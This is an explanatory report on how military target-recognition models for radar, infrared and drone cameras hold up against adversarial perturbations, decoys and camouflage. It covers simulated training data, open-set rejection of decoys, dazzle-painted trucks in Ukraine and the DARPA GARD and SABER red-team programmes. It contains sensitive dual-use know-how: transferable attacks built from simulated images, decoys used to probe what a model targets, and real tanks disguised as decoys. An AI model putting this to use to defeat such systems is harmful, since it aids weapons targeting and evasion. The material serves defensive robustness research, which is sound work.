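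Two groups trained generative networks to make simulated radar images look like measured ones, and classifiers trained on the results reached almost 95% accuracy on real images. According to Camus and colleagues, who cite this work, such networks need measured images to learn from and can't refine images of vehicle types that were missing from their training. The method therefore doesn't help classifiers recognize an enemy's new vehicle.

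Pre-training, in which a network first learns from a large collection of other images, reduces the number of target images needed. In the radar benchmark described earlier, it also prevented most of the clean accuracy loss that PGD training caused on MSTAR. It didn't prevent the harm that Clarysse and colleagues found in their bird classifier, a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet. Starting from an adversarially pre-trained network, as Li and colleagues did for PBCAT, might work better, but they didn't test it on small datasets.

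### Training on simulated radar images

A simulator can produce any number of labelled images from a 3D model of a vehicle, so it is useful when no measured images exist. Inkawhich and colleagues had earlier trained radar classifiers entirely on SAMPLE's simulated images and reached about 91% accuracy on the measured ones. Camus and colleagues point out that the makers of SAMPLE modelled the exact vehicles in the measured images, including their equipment, and shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated counterpart, neither of which can be done for an unidentified vehicle.

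The researchers therefore built a more realistic training set with MOCEM, a simulator developed for the French defence ministry. They took one 3D model of each MSTAR vehicle from the internet and simulated it at every half degree of rotation and three depression angles. This produced about 21,600 images in two weeks on two ordinary computers. The 3D models contained errors that a developer would expect with foreign equipment. The D7 bulldozer was 30 centimetres too long and its blade was in the wrong position, and the guns and turrets of several vehicles pointed the wrong way.

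The earlier methods failed on these data. The combination that had scored 91% on SAMPLE scored 20% on the measured MSTAR images. The problem did not show during training, since all the networks learned the simulated images well. Adversarial training did best of the ten methods, but it reached only 27%, or 54% with random shifts of the vehicles added during training.

Camus and colleagues then combined adversarial training with randomised rendering. For every image in every epoch, the program draws new values for the radar's resolution, the ground's brightness and texture, the sensor noise and the vehicle's position, and deletes half of the vehicle's brightest points at random. This is meant to vary the simulated images so widely that the measured ones fall within their range. For adversarial training, they used a single step of the fast gradient sign method, with a limit on the sum of the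 squared changes, because this worked better than the 50 steps of PGD used earlier. The table shows how accuracy on the measured images rose as they added each component.

| Component added | Accuracy on measured images (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary ResNet18) | 19.3 to 23.5 |
| Random shifts in position | 25.5 to 43.1 |
| Randomised rendering | 50.5 |
| Adversarial training | 66.7 |
| Larger network (DenseNet121) | 73.4 |
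| Average of ten networks | 74.2 |
| Average over 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75.3 |

The ranges in the first two rows depend on the ground brightness the developer assumes. Randomised rendering removes the need to guess it.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here it added 16 points. It probably helped because it discourages the network from relying on faint details, which a simulator is likely to get wrong. The "robust" in the paper's title refers to this gap between simulated and measured images. Camus and colleagues didn't attack the finished networks, so the 75% is clean accuracy. One-step training can also collapse without affecting clean accuracy, so the networks may have little resistance to PGD, let alone to reflectors.

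Results differ widely between vehicles, from 95.9% for the 2S1 howitzer to 47.6% for the BRDM-2. Camus and colleagues describe no separate set of measured images for choosing settings such as the type of attack. If they chose settings by the test results, the 75% average is somewhat too high.

The network trained on simulated images recognised the T-72 in 77.2% of images and the BMP-2 in 80.2%, compared with 71.6% and 67.7% for the network trained on measured images of a different individual vehicle of the same type. The comparison is biased towards simulation, because the other network was an older design without randomised rendering or adversarial training. In a test with five vehicles seen from a limited range of angles, increasing the number of simulated images from 386 to 2,215 raised accuracy from 64.1% to 78.8%.

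*Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) and *IRASNet* (2024) also train on simulated images alone. *Soft Segmented Randomization* criticizes many earlier methods for still using knowledge of the measured images. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) adds images from a second simulator, Salsa, and allows for reflecting points that fall between two pixels. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) adds variations in electromagnetic coupling, the way parts of a vehicle affect each other's echoes. All four aim to improve recognition of measured vehicles, not resistance to an enemy's changes to them.

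### Attacks built in a simulator

An enemy can use simulation too, and with better information, because it owns the vehicles. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker that has neither the defender's network nor any measured images. The attacker simulates radar images of its own vehicles, trains a substitute network on them, and computes pixel changes of up to 16/255. The researchers added these changes to SAMPLE's measured images and tested 11 ordinary networks on the altered images.

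| Method of computing the changes | Attacker uses measured images | Attacker uses simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.9 | 25.0 |
| Best method with simulated images | 78.7 | 42.5 |
| Best method with measured images | 79.5 | 39.5 |

The figures are the average percentage of images the networks misclassified. Random noise of the same size caused errors on at most 0.13% of images, so attacks built with simulated images carry over, though about half as well as those built with measured ones. The 2024 study then improved the substitute network by training it to respond similarly to a simulated image and a noisy copy of it, and by smoothing some of its internal functions. This raised PGD's success rate with simulated images from 25.0% to 47.4%, nearly as high as with measured ones.

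The simulated images were unusually good because they came from SAMPLE, which uses detailed vehicle models and matches the angles of the measured images. An enemy could probably match that quality for its own tanks but would have to predict the radar's viewing angle. Peng and colleagues also trained the 11 networks on the same measured images they later attacked, so the success rates on new images may differ. The attack changes pixels, which requires access to the radar's data.

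If harmful changes carry over from simulated to measured images, robustness gained by training against attacks on simulated vehicles might too. A developer could place simulated reflectors on a simulated tank, train on the images and test the network on measured tanks with reflectors attached. Camus and colleagues trained on simulated vehicles without testing any attack, and the reflector studies described earlier started from measured vehicles, so neither shows whether this would work.

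## Decoys, look-alikes and the option to reject

All the training covered so far starts from a real target that an enemy hides or disguises. An enemy uses a decoy to cause the opposite error, in which the model reports a target where there is none. The decoy is a real object, such as an inflatable tank, and the sensor records it without interference.

### Why decoys need different training

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences, because an altered T-72 is still a T-72. But to label an inflatable T-72 as a decoy rather than a tank, the network has to notice small differences.

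Resisting small changes to an image can conflict with telling a tank from its decoy. Suppose that at some range the images of the two differ by at most 12 brightness levels at any pixel. An image halfway between them is then within 6 levels of both. A network that resists every change of up to 8 levels would have to label this image both "tank" and "decoy", because an attacker could have made it from either. Training against changes of up to 8 levels makes sense only if the two images differ by more than 16 levels at some pixel, and a good decoy seen from far away may not differ that much.

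A decoy has to match its target only in what the sensor measures. That means shape and colour for an ordinary camera, a warm engine deck for a thermal camera, and a few correctly spaced reflectors for radar, which may look nothing like a tank to a person. An inflatable that fools a drone's camera can therefore look cold in infrared, and radar passes through thin fabric. If a decoy reproduces everything a sensor records at a given distance, no training can teach a model to tell it from the target, and the operator needs another sensor, a closer look or a longer one.

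Radar researchers have mostly studied confusers, which are objects that resemble a target by accident, such as a bulldozer that looks like a tank. Confusers are an easier problem than decoys because they aren't designed to fool a model, so models probably perform better on them than they would on decoys.

### Four designs

A developer can add decoys as extra classes, such as "inflatable T-72" alongside "T-72", and train the model on them as on any other vehicle. If a type of decoy has no class of its own, the model still assigns it to one of the existing classes.

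A simpler version puts bulldozers, lorries and decoys into a single class called "other". Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, criticise this design because the network has to gather all unfamiliar objects into one region of its internal representation, even those that closely resemble a target. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with Latin letters as the extra class, and tested it on Devanagari characters. Most fell into the region for letters, but many overlapped with the digits, and the network classified some of these as digits with high confidence.

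The developer can also keep the list of classes unchanged and have the model reject any object whose best score falls below a threshold. This works poorly with softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, which turns the scores for each type into shares that add up to 100%. Softmax uses only the differences between scores. With three vehicle types, scores of 12, 10 and 10 give the first type a share of 79%, and so do scores of 2, 0 and 0. An object that barely resembles any of the types can therefore get as high a confidence as a clear picture of a tank.

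Dhamija and colleagues noticed that unfamiliar objects tend to produce small values in the network's features, the list of numbers from which it computes the scores. Their Objectosphere loss strengthens this tendency by using known non-targets in training:

Target: J_E + λ · max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)²

Known non-target: J_E + λ · ‖F(x)‖²

Here ‖F(x)‖ is the length of the feature list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared features. ξ is the length that targets should reach, and λ is a weight. If ξ is 50, a tank whose feature list has length 30 adds 400λ to the loss, while a bulldozer with the same length adds 900λ. Training therefore lengthens the feature lists of targets and shrinks those of non-targets towards zero.

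J_E is the ordinary loss for a target. For a non-target, it is lowest when the network gives every target type the same probability. With ten types, that minimum is 2.30, while a network that puts 90% on one type and spreads the rest evenly gets a loss of 4.06. In use, the model rejects any object whose feature vector is shorter than a threshold.

| Design | Non-target images needed | Likely result for an unseen decoy |
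|---|---|---|
| Decoys as labelled classes | Many of each decoy | The name of a known decoy, or of the target it imitates |
| One "other" class | A wide mixture | Rejection if it resembles the mixture |
| Objectosphere loss | A wide mixture | Rejection if it activates few of the features that targets do |
| Threshold only | None | Rejection if the model's confidence happens to be low |

All four designs have trouble with realistic decoys. A new decoy with a turret, a barrel and tracks activates the same features as a tank, so its feature values are large even after training with the Objectosphere loss. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, argue that research has neglected such close look-alikes, which an ordinary classifier accepts with high confidence. They check whether there is enough evidence for the class the classifier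 chose, instead of raising the threshold. They report far fewer confident errors on bird species, aircraft types and difficult everyday photographs, but they did not test decoys.

### Radar tests with unseen confusers

The MSTAR tests go back to the 2000s. *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification* (Srinivas, 2013) describes what may have been the first, which used the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as targets and the D7 bulldozer and 2S1 howitzer as confusers. Neither this test nor the ones that extended it used confusers in training, so all of them evaluate the threshold design on unseen objects.

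Wang, Virtue and Yu (2017), in *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*, repeated the test with the same targets and with the 2S1 and the ZIL-131 truck as confusers. At the threshold that accepted 90% of the 588 target images, an ordinary network also accepted 56.1% of the 548 confuser images. They then added a loss term that pulls together the representations of each vehicle type, leaving more room between types for unknown vehicles. This cut the false-alarm rate to 39.9%, and a different term that also pushes the types apart cut it to 20.5%.

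*An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to reject unknown vehicles without using any real confusers. With six known vehicle types, each training round uses four, picked at random, as targets and the other two as stand-ins for unknowns. The comparison with earlier methods used three MSTAR types as known and the other seven as unknown.

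| Method | Targets recognised (%) | Unseen vehicles accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, Wang, Virtue and Yu | 90 | 56.1 |
| Types pulled together and pushed apart, Wang, Virtue and Yu | 90 | 20.5 |
| OpenMax, Wang, Luo and colleagues | 74.9 | 20.7 |
| O-SAR, Wang, Luo and colleagues | 94.4 | 3.4 |
| Rotating stand-ins, Wang, Luo and colleagues | 99.7 | 0.4 |

The first two rows use a different set of confusers from the last three. OpenMax compares an image's features with those typical of each known type and estimates the chance that the image belongs to none of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues gave each older method one fixed threshold, which may not have suited it.

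The network's false-alarm rate was much higher when the viewing angle changed. With six known types and the largest training set, it accepted 0.39% of unknown vehicles in the standard test and 7.99% at a different depression angle. With the smallest training set, the rate at the new angle was 11.46%.

The MSTAR background probably helps here too, but an enemy will put a decoy tank on the same ground as a real one.

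Lee and Kim (2024) show in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* how much such results depend on which vehicles are unknown. They trained a radar network on five MSTAR types, tested whether it would reject the other five, and then swapped the two groups. The table gives the results for their improved version of OpenMax with a quarter of the usual training images. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random unknown vehicle as less familiar than a random known one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

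| Known types | Known vehicles handled correctly (%) | Unknown vehicles accepted (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 71.9 | 17.1 | 0.83 |
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | 67.2 | 46.4 | 0.65 |

The network trained on the tanks and trucks accepted almost half of the unfamiliar armoured vehicles as known types. Lee and Kim conclude that a threshold tuned on a few unknown types becomes less accurate as others appear, and that nobody can retune it on a battlefield for each new type. The problem is worse when training images are scarce. The AUROC of ordinary OpenMax fell from 0.85 with all the training images to 0.55, close to guessing, with 5% of them.

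### Confusers in training

In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), two of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, come closer to what a military developer would do. They used SAMPLE+, which adds MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE. They treated ten vehicle types as targets, used three more as confusers in training with the Objectosphere loss, and kept the remaining types for the test.

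One study tested whether computing power could replace scarce measured images. It trained up to 25 copies of ResNet18, each from different random starting weights, on simulated images plus at most 250 measured ones. It then combined their outputs, either by averaging or with a small extra network that learns which copies to rely on.

| Models | Measured images | AUROC | Target types named correctly, without rejection (%) | All test images handled correctly, with rejection (%) |
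|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.823 | 43.2 | 41.2 |
| 25, averaged | 0 | 0.797 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| One | 250 | 0.912 | 86.2 | 71.0 |
| 25, averaged | 250 | 0.952 | 92.2 | 74.0 |
| 25, extra network | 250 | 0.951 | 91.8 | 76.3 |

Without measured images to train on, using more computing power to average 25 models gave worse results than using one model, because all 25 had learned from the same flawed simulations. Adding 250 measured images, about 19 per vehicle type, raised target accuracy by 43 points, and averaging then added another six.

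The last column is more relevant to decoys than the AUROC. The best models named about 92% of targets correctly when every image showed a target, but handled only about three quarters of the images correctly once confusers were included. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the loss to confusers that the models accepted as two particular target types. An enemy who learned which two types these were would know which decoys to build.

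Flynn and colleagues don't report separate detection and false-alarm rates for the three confusers used in training and for the unseen ones, so it isn't possible to tell how much protection carries over. However, their graphs of feature length plot the unseen confusers separately. With one model, these overlap heavily with the targets even after training on 250 measured images. With 25 models the two groups separate better, so some of the protection does seem to carry over. It is also unclear whether the researchers used the test images to set the rejection threshold. If they did, a system in the field would do worse than the reported results suggest.

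### Visible and thermal images

Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), two of them from the Army Research Laboratory, studied the same problem for cameras in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*. They used the DSIAC dataset, which appears to be the Army's night-vision database described earlier. It shows eight types of vehicle, from a pickup to a T-72, in visible light and infrared. In each experiment they picked five types at random as known and used the other three only in the test.

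The model has an ordinary classifier and a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known type. The ordinary classifier picks the most likely type, and the yes-or-no classifier for that type then accepts or rejects the object. In training, each image updates only two of the yes-or-no classifiers, the one for its own type and the one for the type it is most easily confused with. Updating all of them would bias them toward rejection.

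With the images from all distances combined, this design classified 86.3% of visible and 86.4% of infrared images correctly, counting "unknown" as a sixth answer, while a softmax threshold reached 81.1% and 78.1%. But the AUROC differed by less than the variation between runs (0.949 against 0.947 in visible light and 0.929 against 0.920 in infrared), so some of the gain in accuracy may come from a better-placed threshold. Distance mattered more than the method, as the new design's AUROC in infrared was 0.963 at 1,000 metres and 0.875 at 3,000, where it also varied a lot from run to run.

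Safaei and colleagues don't report detection and false-alarm rates separately, so their results can't be compared with the radar figures. The unknown vehicles were also ordinary ones, and a pickup is much easier to tell from a T-72 than an inflatable T-72 would be.

### Flares

Pilots release flares to draw heat-seeking missiles away from their aircraft. *Missile detection and destruction robot using detection algorithm* (2024) describes how the earliest seekers worked. A spinning patterned disc interrupted the incoming infrared radiation, producing a signal that showed the direction of the heat source. The seeker did not form an image of the aircraft, so a brighter source could pull it off course.

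The paper gives a seeker's field of view as 1 to 2 degrees and reports that a seeker rarely finds the aircraft again after losing it. At a distance of two kilometres, 2 degrees covers about 70 metres, which an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second crosses in about 0.3 seconds. A model that mistakes the flare for the aircraft therefore has very little time to correct the error, whereas a drone circling over a suspected decoy can look again.

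By Planck's law, an ideal surface at 700 kelvin, about the temperature of hot engine metal, radiates about five times as much at a wavelength of 4 micrometres as at 2. A flare at 2,000 kelvin radiates only about a fifth as much at 4 as at 2. Apart from absorption by the air, distance doesn't change these ratios, so a model that receives both wavelengths could learn to reject flares as a labelled class. The model could still fail on a new flare made to match the engine's ratio.

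No public study seems to report detection and false-alarm rates for a neural network trained to ignore flares. The vehicle results above can't substitute for these rates, because a flare and its aircraft appear in the same image and the model has to reject the flare while still tracking the aircraft.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has involved large numbers of decoys. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), a commentary for the defence site War on the Rocks, describes two kinds of unarmed drone that Russia has launched alongside armed ones since 2024, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves and reflects them back to the radar, so that a small drone returns an echo close to that of an armed Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that half the drones in the swarms were decoys, but a Ukrainian news agency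 article he links to gives about 40% in its headline.

According to Maurin, each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. If half of 100 drones are decoys and the defender fires one $500,000 interceptor at each drone, the defender spends $25 million shooting at decoys that cost the attacker less than $500,000. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so using one on each decoy would cost $125,000. With interceptors that cheap, shooting at everything may be safer than relying on a model to pick out the decoys, as long as there are enough interceptors and crews.

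Radar offers one way to tell these drones apart. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) uses micro-Doppler, the small frequency shifts that moving parts such as propellers add to an echo. The method learns a boundary around the known drone types, rejects what falls outside, and sorts the rejected drones into groups, which could reveal a new model of decoy. A lens strengthens a drone's echo but doesn't reproduce the shifts from another drone's propeller. The method might therefore help against the Gerbera, unless the decoy's engine and propeller produce nearly the same shifts as a Shahed's.

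Maurin expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake, so a decoy may work only for a while after it first appears. He presents this as a hypothesis and describes no force that has trained a model this way. He fought at Pokrovsk and later founded a company that makes decoys, so he has experience and a commercial interest. Established outlets do not seem to have reported measured results from training recognition models on captured decoys.

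### Missed targets and wasted shots

A stricter threshold rejects more decoys but also more real targets. In an invented example with 100 real targets, the model accepts 95% of targets and 40% of decoys at a loose threshold, and 70% of targets and 10% of decoys at a strict one. The loose threshold misses 5 targets and the strict one misses 30, however many decoys there are.

| Decoys | Shots wasted, loose | Shots wasted, strict | Shots saved per extra target missed |
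|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 12 |

With 20 decoys, the strict threshold saves six shots but misses 25 more targets, which isn't worth it. With 1,000 decoys, it saves 300 shots for the same 25 missed targets. If destroying a target is worth five missiles, the strict threshold becomes the better choice at about 417 decoys.

If missiles are limited, the strict threshold becomes the better choice at a lower number of decoys. With 1,000 decoys, the loose threshold produces 495 alerts, of which 19% are real, so a battery with 150 missiles hits about 29 targets. The strict threshold produces 170 alerts, of which 41% are real, so the same battery hits about 62 targets. The best threshold therefore changes with the number of decoys, which the defender can only estimate. Flynn and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the share of confusers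 flagged minus the share of targets wrongly flagged, a rule that takes into account neither the number of decoys nor how serious each kind of error is.

### Real targets disguised as decoys

Once a model can reject decoys, a tank crew benefits from making its tank look like a decoy. Suppose 100 real tanks stand among 300 inflatable decoys, and the model rejects 90% of the decoys and 10% of the tanks. The side using the model then fires at 90 tanks and 30 decoys. If the crews copy the decoys' seams and tether ropes well enough, the model also rejects 90% of the tanks, and that side fires at only 10 of them.

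Retraining can't fully solve the problem of real tanks disguised as decoys. If the disguise is perfect, a quarter of the objects that look like decoys are real, whatever the threshold. Firing at all of them takes four missiles per real tank, which may still be worthwhile. Disguising a tank is also easier than building a decoy that imitates a whole tank, since the crew only has to add a few signs of a fake and hide the engine's heat from thermal cameras.

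A model that rejects anything unfamiliar can be fooled even more simply, because netting, branches or an adversarial pattern can make a tank look unlike the training images, and the model then labels it "unknown". The system should therefore refer rejected objects to an operator or another sensor and keep them on the list of possible targets.

An attacker who can alter pixels can also target the rejection score directly. *RODEO* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a detector of unfamiliar images. With ordinary training, the detector's AUROC was 0.843 on unaltered images and 0.0 under a 1,000-step PGD attack, meaning the attack completely reversed its ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images. Adversarial training with generated outliers raised these figures to 0.874 and 0.702. A model with a reject option thus needs more adversarial training than an ordinary classifier. The survey *Out-of-Distribution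 Data* (2024) sets the standard that a model should accept known objects and reject unknown ones, whether or not an attacker has altered them. To meet it, a developer has to run the attack on images of decoys as well as targets.

The enemy can also use decoys to find out what the model accepts. By setting out several versions and recording which ones draw fire, the enemy can learn which features the model takes for a tank's, and which signs of a fake to copy onto real vehicles. Maurin used deception in a similar way near Pokrovsk in January 2025, pretending over the radio to be in a trench while knowing that Russian forces were listening. Two soldiers came out to check it, which showed who held the position.

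## What has been tested in the field, and retraining during war

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns, apparently to defeat the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. The trucks are the closest thing to public field evidence on whether paint can hide a vehicle from a military model, but nobody seems to have published measurements of how well the paint works.

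### Striped trucks

An early sighting of Russian dazzle camouflage, on a single KamAZ truck, was reported on 30 May, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks: roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.

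The paint appeared while Ukraine was stepping up drone strikes on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, RFE/RL reported. One of the drones is the US-made Hornet. Its operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives on it by itself. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which draws on The Telegraph, reports that the Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian vehicles.

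A Russian military blogger thought the paint was meant to disrupt the final dive. The War Zone thinks it was more likely meant to disrupt the search phase, which makes more sense because during the dive the software only has to follow an object that a person has already chosen. High-contrast stripes may even make that easier.

Experts disagreed about how well the paint would work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training data would "certainly" affect its detector. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares said that the stripes would offer very little protection against thermal cameras. The blogger himself doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms. Ukrainian analysts cited in УНИАН's *Камуфляж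 "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* argued that dazzle paint was designed to mislead optical rangefinders aimed at large ships and makes almost no sense against machine vision.

A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not discuss specifics. He said that a human always authorises a strike and can easily recognise a striped truck. The paint can therefore help only if both the software and the operator miss the truck.

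In August, TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* reported that Russian forces had begun painting trucks orange instead of the usual blue. Petro Andryushchenko, an adviser to the mayor of Mariupol, didn't know whether they wanted to confuse drones or had run out of blue paint. In September, Цензор.НЕТ's *Дронарі SIGNUM уразили замасковану російську вантажівку* reported that a Ukrainian drone unit had destroyed an ammunition truck repainted in bright civilian colours, reportedly to disguise it from AI-guided drones. The unit's operators had found the truck themselves.

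That strike shows that the paint didn't fool the people involved, but not whether it fooled any software. Drone units also publish videos of the trucks they hit, not of the trucks nobody noticed, so videos of burning striped trucks would still appear online even if stripes halved the software's detection rate. To measure the effect, someone would need recordings of striped and ordinary trucks on the same roads and a count of how many of each the software flagged.

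### Paint that the training data lack

Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone used a Ukrainian model to compute the stripes. A crew can paint them without knowing anything about the software. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images used to train the classifier.

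Paint that hasn't been optimised to fool a detector usually degrades detection much less than a computed pattern does, as Zhou and colleagues showed in simulator tests. But their detectors had learned from photographs of cars in every colour. De Cubber suggests that a detector trained on Russian vehicles may rely on forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol, and the performance of such a detector could fall much more when a crew paints over both.

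Ordinary adversarial training does little about this because its perturbation budget is too small for the search to produce a striped truck. The direct remedy is to photograph striped trucks, label them as trucks and retrain the model. No new search is needed, because the stripes don't change in response to the new weights.

A developer can also prepare in advance by training on simulated trucks in hundreds of random colour schemes, so that the model stops relying on colour. But colour may be the main difference between a military KamAZ and a civilian one. RFE/RL notes that military and civilian traffic share the roads that the drones patrol, and De Cubber warns that a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. For the same reason, military trucks painted in civilian colours are a worse problem than striped ones. A model trained to treat orange trucks as possible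 targets will mistake more civilian orange trucks for military ones.

### The retraining cycle

The retraining cycle starts when someone notices the new paint, which is easy for a person watching the video. Developers then need images, thousands of them according to Humphreys, and social media has far fewer. Most would have to come from the drones' own cameras, and a model learns less from fifty frames of one truck than from one frame each of fifty trucks.

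People have to do much of the labelling, because the old model fails on the trucks that most need labels. At 30 seconds per image, 3,000 images take 25 hours, which five people can finish in one or two long mornings. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD then lengthens a one-day training update to almost eight days.

Developers have to check a retrained model for new errors before releasing it. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or printing on a building. The model also has to keep recognising trucks that nobody has repainted. The new weights then have to reach the drones. Single-use drones need them before launch, so updating stocks already at the front is probably the slowest part. According to an Economist article published in Spanish by Infobae, Ukraine aims to build 10 million drones this year, and new ones could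 leave the factory with the latest model.

A rough calculation shows which of these steps matter most. Suppose that drones film N trucks a day, that a share s of them carries the new paint, and that the paint makes the software miss an extra share d of those. If developers need M images and get k from each truck, then

time to collect the images = M / (N · s · k)

extra trucks missed meanwhile = N · s · d · M / (N · s · k) = d · M / k

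The share of repainted trucks cancels out of the second formula because when more trucks are repainted, the software misses more each day but the images arrive proportionally faster. The table uses invented values: 500 trucks a day, 3,000 images at 50 per truck, an extra 40% of repainted trucks missed, and ten days in total for labelling, training, checking and distribution.

| | 2% of trucks repainted | 50% of trucks repainted |
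|---|---|---|
| Time to collect the images | 6 days | 6 hours |
| Extra trucks missed during collection | 24 | 24 |
| Extra trucks missed during the next ten days | 40 | 1,000 |

Once the paint is common, almost all the damage comes from the ten days after collection, so a defender gains most by shortening that period. Repainting the whole fleet at once works best for the painter, because a few early trucks reveal the pattern while protecting hardly anything.

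It's unclear which side adapts faster in practice. The two patterns on the trucks appeared within days or weeks of each other, and the reports of orange and civilian colours followed two to four months later, but these are sightings of only a few vehicles, so they are weak evidence of how fast a fleet can change. Brave1's spokesman told The Economist that Ukraine adapts faster than Russia, but he has an interest in saying so and gave no times. Humphreys describes a cycle in which each paint scheme works until the developers have retrained their models, and then the crews change it.

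The side retraining the model probably has the advantage over paint that nobody has optimised to fool it, because one update serves every drone built afterwards, while each truck has to be painted separately. The stripes may also make trucks easier to find, since The War Zone points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and a drone could learn to hunt for them. A model that has learned stripes, swirls and orange may handle the next scheme better, although retraining on many kinds of patch helped only partly against unfamiliar ones. That advantage would shrink if Russia recovered a working model from a crashed drone and computed patterns against it, because each new coat of paint could then exploit weaknesses in the latest model.

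### Tyres on aircraft

Russia began laying old tyres on parked bombers and strike aircraft around August 2023. The War Zone published a satellite image from 28 August that year of a Tu-95MS at the Engels air base with tyres on its wings and central fuselage. It suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that match sensor images against stored ones. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

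Moore's remark is stronger evidence than anything published about the trucks, because she was describing how models behave and had no part in the Russian effort. But she gave no figures and didn't name the models. She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example", so the US military may have its own classified tests.

The tyres are also easier to counter than paint on a moving truck. A parked bomber stays in a known place, so a seeker that compares the scene with a stored picture might need only a recent satellite photograph. A neural network that has to find any aircraft on any airfield needs many examples with tyres arranged in different ways.

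### GARD and SABER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded much of the work on defences through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA's *GARD* lists public products including Armory, a testbed for repeating evaluations of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences; and APRICOT, the older patch collection from the retraining experiments described earlier.

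In March 2024, Matt Turek of DARPA said that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks, and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had received some of the tools. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports his remarks and notes that the programme's budget request fell from $10 million for 2024 to nothing for 2025, as the programme was ending. Turek gave no accuracy figures, and the handover doesn't show that any fielded system uses the defences.

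According to DARPA's *SABER*, a newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is based on the premise that the security risks of battlefield AI are largely unknown and that the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats published results as an upper bound on what attacks can do, because researchers usually had the model's weights and full control of its input.

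SABER assembles a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack two existing systems. The team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle and to make a drone fail on reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The team may attack the model, the sensors or the data used for retraining, but it gets no passwords or model weights in advance.

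Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager, gives the formula for the team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C), with P = N / B

B is the system's performance without an attack and N its performance under attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 12 under attack, so that P, which is N divided by B, is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 2. R rises to 2.5 if the attack cuts the speed to 6 kilometres an hour, but also if the speed stays at 12 and T falls to 0.2. A developer who wants to know whether a hardened model is better should therefore look at P alone. SABER aims to raise R by 20% in the third experiment and 40% in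 the fourth, so its targets measure the attackers' progress.

DARPA made several awards in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists one of $3.9 million to BAE Systems, dated 1 February, and HigherGov (2026) gives its end date as 31 January 2028. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) has a second notice of the same date, for $4.7 million, but does not name the recipient. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results seem to be public yet, and some may never be, since Bastian's chart of the programme shows controlled and classified work separately.

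### What a convincing field test would include

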